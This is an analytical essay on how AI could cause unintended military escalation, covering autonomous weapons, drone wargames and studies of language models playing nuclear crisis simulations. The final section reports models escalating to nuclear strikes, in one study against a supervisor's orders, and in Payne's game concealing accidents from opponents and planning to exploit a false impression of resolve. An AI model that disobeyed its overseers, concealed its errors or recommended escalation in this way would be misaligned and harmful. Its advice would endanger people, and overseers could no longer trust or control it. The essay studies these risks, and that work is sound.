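Miscalculation can also escalate a conflict even when nobody has to decide quickly. Johnson cites a 2022 CNAS war game about Taiwan, in which unintended escalation could quickly spiral because each side crossed red lines it did not know about. Players who did not know that a particular target was off limits needed more information about the other side, not an extra hour to decide, and they could have learned much of that information before the crisis.

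### Would distrust of AI make leaders cautious?

Horowitz raises the possibility that the risks of AI will make leaders more careful about using it. Militaries want weapons that work, and they test them strictly. Leaders also want to control any use of nuclear weapons, so they have strong reasons not to hand the decision to a machine that might fail. Many predictions of AI-driven escalation assume that governments will ignore these reasons.

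He argues that people often trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and eventually about the right amount, so he doesn't conclude that caution will prevail. Automation bias is the main danger in the first stage. In the second, people reject tools that would have helped them, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones.

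Distrust of AI could also cause a miscalculation. A commander who ignored an AI that correctly recognised a false alarm would lose a useful check. For nuclear warnings, a little distrust is probably still safer than none, and Horowitz suggests that it could offset automation bias.

Caution will probably also vary between countries. Horowitz expects states confident in their second-strike capability to take fewer risks with AI, because they have less need for speed. Vulnerable nuclear states, such as North Korea and perhaps Pakistan, would have more reason to automate. He also thinks autocratic leaders may prefer machines to soldiers who might disobey. China's growing nuclear arsenal should make it less worried about a first strike, and so less inclined to automate, but Xi's purges of senior officers suggest that he does not fully trust his military, which could make automation more attractive.

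Horowitz says the evidence is too thin to settle the question. His argument is a good reason not to assume that every government will use AI recklessly, but it is weaker for conventional war, where each side would have much more to gain from speed and a single error would seem less catastrophic.

### Phone lines and military talks

Governments can try to regain time by talking to each other. During the Cuban missile crisis, one of Khrushchev's messages took around 12 hours to reach Kennedy. In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct teletype link, the first "hotline".

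A hotline does not give a government more time before a missile arrives, and a denial alone is weak evidence of innocence. If an innocent government would always deny attacking and a guilty one would do so 80 per cent of the time, a denial would reduce a 50 per cent suspicion only to 44 per cent. A call is more useful when the other side can do something that an attacker would not, such as turning its aircraft round or explaining where a stray plane is. That usually takes hours rather than minutes, so hotlines are likely to help more in a naval crisis than after a missile warning.

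Crisis calls work only if both sides answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. By April 2024 US Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin was speaking to his Chinese counterpart again (Robertson, *Austin speaks with Chinese counterpart in latest reopening of talks*, 2024). That November the Chinese minister refused to meet Austin, the first breakdown in talks in a year according to Robertson's *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (2024).

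Communication channels between the Chinese and US militaries have improved in 2026. The commander of the Chinese forces responsible for the Taiwan area and the head of US forces in the Pacific have held their first bilateral meeting, in Canada, according to *中美两军恢复战区级沟通意味着什么 建立机制降低风险* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 中华网. This contact may be the most useful one in a clash near Taiwan, because the two commanders would learn of the clash long before most officials in either capital.

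At the Washington summit in September, the US and Chinese militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026). Officials from both sides met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). It was the working group's fourth meeting, and a Chinese defence spokesperson said the aim was to avoid "misunderstanding and miscalculation" (Xinhua, *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.*, 2026).

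The memorandum has been harder to finish. In mid-November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen a few days later, they agreed to draw up an action plan for a relationship of "strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). An agreement to draw up a plan gives a commander little help in a crisis, but regular meetings could make officers more willing to pick up the phone. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, the Chinese analyst Wang Zichen said that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make stability more durable.

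The separate channel for AI incidents could cover a case that ordinary hotlines handle badly. If an American drone malfunctioned and fired at a Chinese ship, Washington would need to persuade Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered the attack. Horowitz notes that it is hard to show that a software failure was an accident. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, argue for regular contact before anything goes wrong. Horowitz proposes an agreement, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which states would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. He expects it to work best in peacetime. In a war, either side could call a deliberate attack a malfunction.

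## Autonomous weapons and clashes that nobody ordered

The captain of the *Vincennes* had less than four minutes, but he still decided whether to fire. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. If autonomous weapons from two rival states met, they could start a fight that no leader intended, which would be accidental escalation.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

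Remotely piloted drones and decision-support systems such as Maven are not autonomous weapons. A person flies the drone, picks the target and fires. A decision-support system proposes targets, and a person approves them.

Automatic air defences are harder to classify. In its automatic mode, the US Patriot system fires at whatever its software classifies as an incoming missile, which seems to meet the definition of an autonomous weapon. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) calls Patriot semi-autonomous and notes that such systems have operated for decades. They defend a known place against a narrow class of targets while a crew watches, so they are less likely to start a fight than a weapon that searches for targets, such as Israel's Harpy. The Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into the radar. CNAS considers it virtually indistinguishable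 from an autonomous weapon.

Often only software separates a remotely controlled drone from an autonomous one. If an enemy jams the radio link to the operator, the drone either stops being useful or acts on its own. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and their shared weakness is this link. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to help defend Taiwan, because communication may be impossible there.

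Armies have used armed drones that choose their own targets in a few conflicts but not widely, according to activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). There is no well-documented case of two states' autonomous weapons starting a fight with each other, so the evidence comes from other automated systems, wargames and incidents with remotely piloted drones.

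### The flash crash and the "flash war"

People who fear a "flash war" often compare it to the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon, an investment company began selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. It used a program that sold faster when other people traded more, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms' programs bought some of the contracts. The firms soon held more than they wanted, and their programs began selling the contracts to each other. The official report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, called this a "hot potato" effect.

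Passing the same contracts back and forth increased the volume of trading, so the company's program sold even faster, although there were few real buyers. The price fell by about 3 per cent between 2.41 and 2.44 pm, and by more than 5 per cent in total before 2.46. Then an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover.

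Each of these programs followed a rule that its owners thought sensible, and the rules interacted to cause the crash without any of them needing to malfunction. This part of the analogy holds for weapons, because two navies could also write sensible rules that are dangerous in combination. The navies would be even less likely to notice the danger, since each keeps its rules secret.

A clash between autonomous weapons would be more dangerous than runaway trading because nobody could halt two navies at once or undo the sinking of a ship. An exchange can stop both sides of a trade at the same time, and the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices that afternoon.

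The comparison with trading programs also overstates the danger of autonomous weapons in some ways. A trading program can sell thousands of contracts in seconds, but a patrol boat has a few weapons with limited range, and a missile takes minutes to reach a distant target. The boat also has no authority to order the rest of the navy to attack. Two patrols could destroy each other in a minute, but the clash would become a flash war only if governments had automated the later decisions as well.

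### Patriot's errors in 2003

Software can also misidentify what it detects. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, trusted it.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot whose jet the software had classified as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that the officer in charge had ordered the crew only to make the launchers ready. But the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, even though the officer did not intend to shoot.

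The two errors amount to about 1 for every 20,000 sorties, since coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 in the war. But Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, so about a fifth of the targets they attacked were friendly. As with early-warning alarms, mistakes would make up a much larger share of engagements on a peacetime patrol, where real attacks almost never happen, even if an autonomous weapon's software were much more accurate than Patriot's.

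### An encounter in the Taiwan Strait

Suppose four American uncrewed boats are heading north through the Taiwan Strait at night and six Chinese ones are heading south. Each travels at 30 kilometres an hour, so the gap closes by one kilometre a minute. The American boats are programmed to switch on their targeting radar if another vessel blocks their way, and to return fire. The Chinese boats are programmed to treat a targeting radar as the start of an attack.

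| Minute | Distance | What happens | Who could stop it | What the rules of engagement decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 km | Each patrol detects the other | Officers on either side, by turning their boats away | How close a patrol may come |
| 5 | 10 km | Both patrols broadcast recorded warnings | Officers on either side, by calling the other | Whether boats must stop after a warning |
| 8 | 7 km | Chinese jamming cuts the Americans' link to their boats | Chinese officers, by ending the jamming or turning back | Whether a boat without a link goes home |
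| 14 | 1 km | A Chinese boat blocks an American one, which switches on its targeting radar | A Chinese operator, if the boat needs permission to fire | Whether a targeting radar counts as an attack |
| 14, seconds later | 1 km | The Chinese boat fires and the American boats fire back | Probably nobody | When the boats must cease fire |
| 16 | Under 1 km | Several boats are burning, and missile units on shore receive their positions | The units' commanders | Whether the units may attack crewed ships nearby |

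People have enough time to intervene until the last few seconds before the shooting, and by then officers have passed up four chances to end the encounter peacefully. If each chance had a 90 per cent probability of success, independently of the others, only one encounter in 10,000 would lead to shooting. If the rules removed two of the chances, one in 100 would. In reality the chances would not be independent, because officers on both sides would be less willing to back down when relations were bad.

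The rule for what the boats do when they lose their link may matter most. If the American boats went home whenever they lost contact, the encounter would end at minute 8. But China could then force every American patrol home by jamming its link, so the US Navy would have a strong reason to let the boats carry on. As a compromise, the boats could continue but keep their weapons and targeting radar off until the link returned.

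Neither side could check the other's rules in advance. According to CNAS, a rival cannot readily verify a drone's rules of engagement or whether it is under remote control. CNAS also warns that a state might deliberately provoke a drone to learn how its owners have programmed it. A Chinese officer might therefore order the blocking move at minute 14 as an experiment, without expecting a fight.

Existing safety agreements offer little help. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, some require precautions that an uncrewed vessel cannot take, such as keeping a lookout, and others explicitly cover only crewed vessels and aircraft. CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested possible new rules in a tabletop exercise set about six years ahead. In the scenario, a US carrier group supported the Philippines in the South China Sea, and both superpowers deployed large uncrewed forces.

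The experts in the exercise concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its drones even if China refused to. Tom Shugart, the former submarine commander who organised the exercise, argued that the United States would give up little, because it would probably program its drones that way anyway. The proposal is sensible for ordinary patrols, but Shugart accepts that either side might set such rules aside in a serious crisis, when they would be needed most.

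The most important decision in the example comes at minute 16. If the missile commanders wait, both countries have lost some boats and can argue about whose fault it was. If they sink a crewed destroyer, hundreds of people may die. CNAS points out that missile warfare at sea favours whoever attacks effectively first, so the commanders would feel some of the first-strike pressure described earlier.

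### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, describes a wargame in which players representing the United States, Japan, South Korea, China and North Korea could choose how much autonomy to give their forces. At one point, American and Japanese systems automatically responded with force to an unexpected North Korean missile launch. Wong and colleagues concluded that the speed of the autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation.

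Wong and colleagues did not estimate how often this would happen in a real crisis, and one exploratory game could not support such an estimate. The weapons in a wargame also behave as the organisers assume they would. If machines in the game respond instantly and with force, it can show what might follow, but not whether real machines would respond that way. Wong and colleagues recommended more games and said that militaries should examine the escalation risks of new systems before using them.

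More surprisingly, players changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This resembles a driver in a game of chicken throwing the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve. It works only if the other driver sees it happen. If CNAS is right that a rival can't tell whether a drone is autonomous, a government that gave up control to look determined might deter no one and lose its chance to stop a clash.

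Wong and colleagues also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation. In the Taiwan Strait example, a Chinese boat that slowed at minute 13 might be offering the Americans a way out. An experienced captain would probably recognise this, but software would need a rule for it.

### Why losing a machine escalates less

The best evidence against the flash-war argument is that governments react much less strongly to losing a machine than to losing people. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, tested this with 28 people with military experience, divided into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after the fictional country of Katunia shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. For four teams, the aircraft was a Predator drone; for the other three, it had a crew of four, who all died.

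All three teams that lost a crew proposed military strikes, and none of the four that lost a drone did. If three teams would have proposed strikes regardless of the type of aircraft, the chance that they would be exactly the three that lost a crew was 1 in 35. The discussions also support Lin-Greenberg's explanation. An officer on a team that had lost a crew said that "the gloves are off", while one drone team agreed that "we are not going to war over a Predator" and joked about sending Katunia a bill.

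Seven teams is a small sample, so Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers. They too preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued. This suggests that deaths are not the only reason for the difference.

Two incidents in 2015 fit the pattern. In October, Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria. Russia may have reacted more strongly the second time partly because it was angry at another incident so soon after the first.

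On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy surveillance drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the lack of a crew prevented a wider war. That seems right, but the United States still came close to launching air strikes. Trump had approved them, and said he called them off ten minutes before they were due because they might have killed 150 people. A president who expected fewer deaths, or cared less about them, might have gone ahead.

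This evidence applies to only part of the Taiwan Strait example. Lin-Greenberg's teams had lost an unarmed drone, and nobody had died. If the two patrols destroyed only each other, both governments would probably respond with restraint. But if an American boat mistook a Chinese fishing vessel for an attacker and killed its crew, Beijing would be responding to the deaths of its citizens, and it would matter little that the American boat was uncrewed.

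### Cheap losses may mean more clashes

A state that expects a mild response to shooting down a drone has less reason to hold fire. In a separate wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players may be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones for this reason. In 2019, an Iranian general said that his forces had shot down an American drone but chosen not to fire at a crewed American aircraft flying near it. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* quotes Lin-Greenberg's later argument that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder". States can now take actions that are more hostile than a protest but less serious than killing a pilot.

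Whether this makes war more or less likely depends on how often clashes happen and how likely each one is to lead to war. Suppose one crewed aircraft is shot down every decade, with a 5 per cent chance that this leads to war. If drones replace crewed aircraft and each loss is a tenth as likely to lead to war, the risk per loss falls to 0.5 per cent. The total risk per decade would then be about 2.5 per cent with five losses, half what it was, but about 9.5 per cent with twenty, almost double. Nobody knows how many more clashes there would be between the United States and China, so the wargames can't show which case is more realistic.

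Each loss may also become more dangerous as losses accumulate. Lin-Greenberg expects states to respond more forcefully if repeated attacks seriously weaken their forces, particularly when they have few drones. One of his drone teams planned to send fighter jets to escort the next drone and threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again, so a second incident could have put pilots in danger.

In March 2023, a Russian fighter harassed and collided with an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, causing it to crash. CNAS (2024) points out that the fighter's conduct would have broken the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed. Extending such agreements to drones would at least remove the excuse that the rules don't cover them.

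### New forces on both sides

Encounters are likely to become more frequent because both countries plan to deploy many drones in the Pacific. On 30 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together the US military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. A memo of 30 November sets a 7 January deadline for nominating its commander.

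Congress would normally have to authorise such a command, but according to the memo, the defence secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass legislation. The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed forces quickly and in large numbers. The deadlines Vincent lists concern careers in robotics, purchasing powers and the choice of a commander, not rules for when drones may fire. The command also covers more than its name suggests, since many of its drones have remote operators.

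China may be quicker to deploy systems that don't yet work well. In testimony to a US congressional commission in March, Horowitz (2026) said that China tolerates more risk from imperfect systems and has fewer industrial constraints. He thinks China could easily take the lead in new underwater technology, including uncrewed vessels, which would be especially useful in narrow waters such as the Taiwan Strait. Underwater encounters would be harder to control than the one in the table. Radio barely works underwater, so an officer on shore could not easily recall a vessel.

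Larger forces also leave less human attention for each drone. Drones in a swarm coordinate with each other, so one person can supervise many of them. But if 20 drone boats all need a decision within the same minute, their operator has an average of three seconds for each.

### Two more years of talks in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to begin drafting possible rules for autonomous weapons, with a deadline in 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the proposals could be legally binding or optional. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had wanted to begin negotiating firmer rules at once. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. According to The Science Diplomat, the United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement.

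The talks take place under a convention whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a deal. Any rules would also come after the American command is due to start, and by then both militaries may have many more of the weapons. A weak text that the United States and China accepted would still do more to prevent a clash between them than a strict treaty that neither signed.

Verification would be a problem even with goodwill on both sides. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare AI with two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, that looked identical from the outside. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, so inspectors measured the neutrons from the warheads to tell the missiles apart. No instrument can identify a drone's software this way, and even if one could, the owner could install different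 software the next day.

This is why CNAS prefers rules about things that others can observe, such as a drone's position, markings and radio broadcasts. It also proposes a signal to show that a drone's operators have lost control of it. At minute 8 in the Taiwan Strait, such a signal would have shown the Chinese officers that the Americans could not stop the boats, which is a good reason not to block their way.

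## Crisis simulations played by language models

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can suggest what a whole country should do next, while the software on a drone boat decides only what that boat does. Since 2024, researchers have tested language models by having them make decisions in imaginary crises. In RAND's wargame, people decided how much autonomy to give machines, but in these experiments the models choose among talks, sanctions, air strikes and nuclear attacks.

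These simulations show how a particular model acts or advises in a scripted crisis, and which changes to the script make it more aggressive. How often a model starts a war or uses nuclear weapons in them is not an estimate of how likely either is in reality, because the researchers choose the crisis and real leaders may never ask for a model's advice.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model play eight fictional countries at once for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. All five models they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated, even when the game began without a conflict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, and nuclear attacks were rare. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025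 study that found similar behaviour in 12 later models. Better reasoning did not prevent escalation, and nuclear strikes occurred even against a supervisor's orders.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of experts and language models in the same simulated crisis. Working in 48 teams, 214 national-security experts advised a US president on a stand-off near the Taiwan Strait between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats. Halfway through, an American AI weapon misfired and caused casualties among the militia. The researchers then asked three models to simulate such teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 matched the experts on only ten actions, and GPT-4o on nine.

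All three models were more likely than the experts to tell forces to hold fire unless fired upon, so they were not simply more aggressive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon handle targeting. A clearer weakness was that the simulated players' personalities made no significant difference, even when the researchers described them all as pacifists or all as aggressive sociopaths. The simulated discussions also contained little real disagreement, so they would miss cases where one stubborn member of a human team stops a bad idea.

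### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known experiment. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers that resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each rival and one against itself, for a total of 21 games.

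On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They could choose from 30 actions on an updated version of Herman Kahn's escalation ladder. Payne gave each action a score, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions.

| Score | Action |
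|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military actions |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 175 to 350 | Move nuclear weapons forward, test one, or threaten the enemy's forces |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
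| 575 and 725 | Larger nuclear attacks |
| 850 and 950 | Threaten the enemy's cities, then give a final warning |
| 1000 | Nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres |

A model that played to win had good reasons to escalate. The side with the higher-scoring action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the rules did not count civilian deaths. In one scenario, both leaders were told that success required "decisive nuclear action".

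### What the 95 per cent figure counts

Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* reported that at least one tactical nuclear weapon went off in 20 of the 21 games. This reading has a basis in the paper and in King's College London's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, which both give 95 per cent as the share of games with "tactical nuclear use".

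But the figure counts games in which at least one side took an action scoring 450 or more. That includes the threats at 850 and 950, in which neither side fires a weapon. Payne mentions three strategic threats that came before either side had used a nuclear weapon. If those threats came in three different games and no nuclear strike followed, only 17 games, or 81 per cent, had any nuclear use. The true figure is therefore probably between 81 and 95 per cent. It may also include strikes that no model chose, because the game sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one.

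Payne's second 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which both sides at least signalled that they might use nuclear weapons, by taking an action that scored 125 or more. At least one side did so in every game. In 76 per cent of games, at least one side took an action that scored 850 or more.

Neither figure is a share of decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) wrongly says the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time". The two sides together made about 31 decisions in an average game. If each decision independently had a 10 per cent chance of scoring 450 or more, 96 per cent of games would include at least one such action. The real rate per decision was probably of the order of 10 per cent. According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, even the most aggressive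 model chose such actions in at most 11 per cent of its decisions.

### What the deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline in their scenario and could last 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines between turns 12 and 20, when the side with more territory would win.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when games had a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline, and its median peak score rose from 175 to 900. It reached 450 or higher in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every deadline game. Claude did worse with a deadline, winning only two of six games against its rivals, compared with all six of its open-ended games against them.

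In one game, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It wrote that there was "no future turn to recover", chose a tactical nuclear strike and won. In another, GPT-5.2 had held back for many turns, so Gemini predicted that it would launch an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes. Gemini accurately remembered its opponent's past behavior but misjudged its resolve.

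Payne's deadlines made a defeat final, but they did not shorten the time for each decision. A model could work on its last move for as long as on its first. The result is therefore better evidence about the fear of losing a last chance than about whether having less time makes a crisis more dangerous. A leader could feel that fear even in a crisis that lasted for months.

The deadline games also used different scenarios. They involved a race for rare minerals, an expected nuclear attack, the overthrow of a government and a military stand-off, while the open-ended games were about alliances and shifts in power. Payne accepts that this prevents the effect of the deadlines from being fully isolated. Playing each scenario both with and without a deadline would solve the problem.

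### Accidents and concessions

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an action that scored 125 or more, the game had a 5, 10 or 15 per cent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. The chance depended on how high the model had rated the risk of miscalculation. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Accidents occurred on 46 turns, across 18 of the 21 games.

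The prompts invited the models to consider telling their opponents about accidents, but none disclosed one. Horowitz warned that it is hard to prove a software failure was an accident, but the models never tried. Some saw an advantage in staying silent. After one accident, for example, Gemini planned to exploit the impression that it was more willing to take risks than it really was. The models also treated their opponents' accidents as deliberate.

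Three games reached an all-out nuclear attack, but only Gemini chose it, on the fourth turn of the scenario that called for decisive nuclear action. The other two attacks were accidents, after GPT-5.2 had chosen actions that scored 950 and 725. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's accidents could only make things worse, and that his paper includes them in its totals for how the models behaved. Real accidents can also reduce violence, as when a missile fails to launch, but it is reasonable to study the ones that add to it because those are the dangerous ones. The second objection is more serious, because it is misleading to count accidents as a model's own choices.

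No model chose any of the eight concessions. The most conciliatory action they took was to return all forces to their original positions, which they did 45 times (6.9 per cent of decisions). Nuclear attacks and strategic threats rarely made an opponent back down. After an action that scored 450 or more, the other side de-escalated in 4 of 28 cases.

Payne suggests that training may make models readier to escalate than to give in, or that they see any concession as ruinous for their reputation. The simulation's design may also have discouraged concessions, because the side with the lower-scoring action lost territory, and several scenarios included warnings that backing down would lead to disaster. But the rules can't easily explain why models returned to the start line, which scored 0, on 45 occasions and never made a symbolic concession, which scored −5. They would have lost hardly any more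 territory by choosing −5 than by choosing 0.

### Making a model less aggressive

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated a version of Rivera and colleagues' game to test whether an ordinary user could make a model more restrained. They used Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, because they expected it to escalate easily. They scored actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran ten games with each change they tested.

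One change lowered the model's "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are. The others added fewer than 50 words to the instructions.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| Ask for a plan that limits unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lower the temperature to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
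| Lower the temperature to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for thoughts on how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Without changes, the eight countries took about six nuclear actions in total over ten games. When Elbaum and Panter asked the model to think about de-escalation, the countries took none.

Lowering the temperature probably helped because extreme actions were among the model's less likely answers, so a less random model chose them less often. A lower temperature would not help with a model whose most likely answer is a nuclear strike. A separate problem with the de-escalation prompt is that Elbaum and Panter did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a country that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

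The paper concludes that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model in one game is too little evidence for that. The experiment does show that a few words can greatly change a model's advice. This is only partly reassuring, because an official who wants a tough answer could presumably get one just as easily.

### 380,000 answers on nuclear policy

In August 2026, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, published a much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. In each escalation scenario, a model acted as an adviser to a real nuclear-armed state and chose one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening to use nuclear weapons,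 or using them. Eight American and Chinese models answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

The share of answers in which the models chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these choices were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did.

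The answers were often inconsistent. All five runs agreed on 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent a model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. This matters if staff ask a question once and trust the reply. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, and three officers each ask it separately, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will get that recommendation.

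In otherwise identical scenarios, the share of nuclear answers, averaged across the models, was 31 per cent when North Korea was making the decision and about 10 per cent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference may be sensible, because states have different nuclear policies.

They also tested pressure by adding sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This significantly increased the share of nuclear answers for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. GPT-5.2's share rose by 4 points, which is much smaller than the change in its behavior in Payne's deadline games, so alarming language alone is unlikely to explain that change.

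The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether experts would threaten nuclear force more or less often than the models. Its five options also leave out private talks and requests for more information. In a small sample of escalation prompts where models could reject all the options, they did so in 19 per cent of answers.

### The same question in Japanese

Touchent (2026) found in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* that the decision to launch can depend on the language of the prompt. Nine models advised Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource called "oranium". Only Alpha had nuclear weapons. The first nine rounds were fixed, and the model chose Alpha's move in the final round on a scale from 0 (do nothing) to 10 (nuclear launch). A launch would destroy Beta and win the game with no risk of retaliation. The instructions included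 the information that Alpha's leaders expected to win, but did not mention civilians or ethics.

Touchent ran three versions of the simulation, each 30 times in each of four languages. Alpha was losing badly in one, level with the other side in another, and certain to win anyway in the third. When the sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93 per cent of runs in English but only 17 per cent in Japanese. When Alpha was certain to win, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and none in Japanese. When Alpha was losing, Sonnet launched in 97 per cent of runs in English and 90 per cent in Japanese, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 per cent in English and 43 per cent in Japanese.

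Models sometimes launched more often in other languages than in English. When Alpha was already winning, Gemini Pro 3.1 launched in 53 per cent of runs in English, 13 per cent in Japanese, and 100 per cent in French and Portuguese. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs in every language.

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the version in which Alpha was already winning.

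| Language of the prompt | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| English | 93% launched | 37% launched |
| Japanese | 80% launched | 7% launched |

The language of the reasoning therefore mattered more than the language of the prompt. Telling the model to do all its analysis in English, which it was already using, raised launches from 40 to 93 per cent. This is at least as worrying as the effect of Japanese, because an official could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to change the advice.

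Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons, which often deal with the victims of the atomic bombs, may have influenced the models. Claude's reasoning in Japanese did mention moral costs more often. But another Claude model translated the prompts, so small differences in wording could also have contributed. The drop for Gemini suggests that the effect does not come only from how Claude models read each other's translations.

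### From the game to a real crisis

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, with very different results.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One decision with five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Up to 40 turns | 450 or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Up to 12 to 20 turns | 450 or higher in every game |
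| Touchent, in English | One last move, no retaliation possible | Launch in every answer |

Part of the difference comes from counting games rather than answers. A model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use per decision would produce at least one use in 47 per cent of games with 31 decisions. But this can't explain why the rate in a single decision ranged from under 2 per cent to 100 per cent. GPT-5.2's choices depend heavily on the rules and the wording, so it has no fixed tendency to use nuclear weapons that a researcher could extrapolate from a game to a real crisis.

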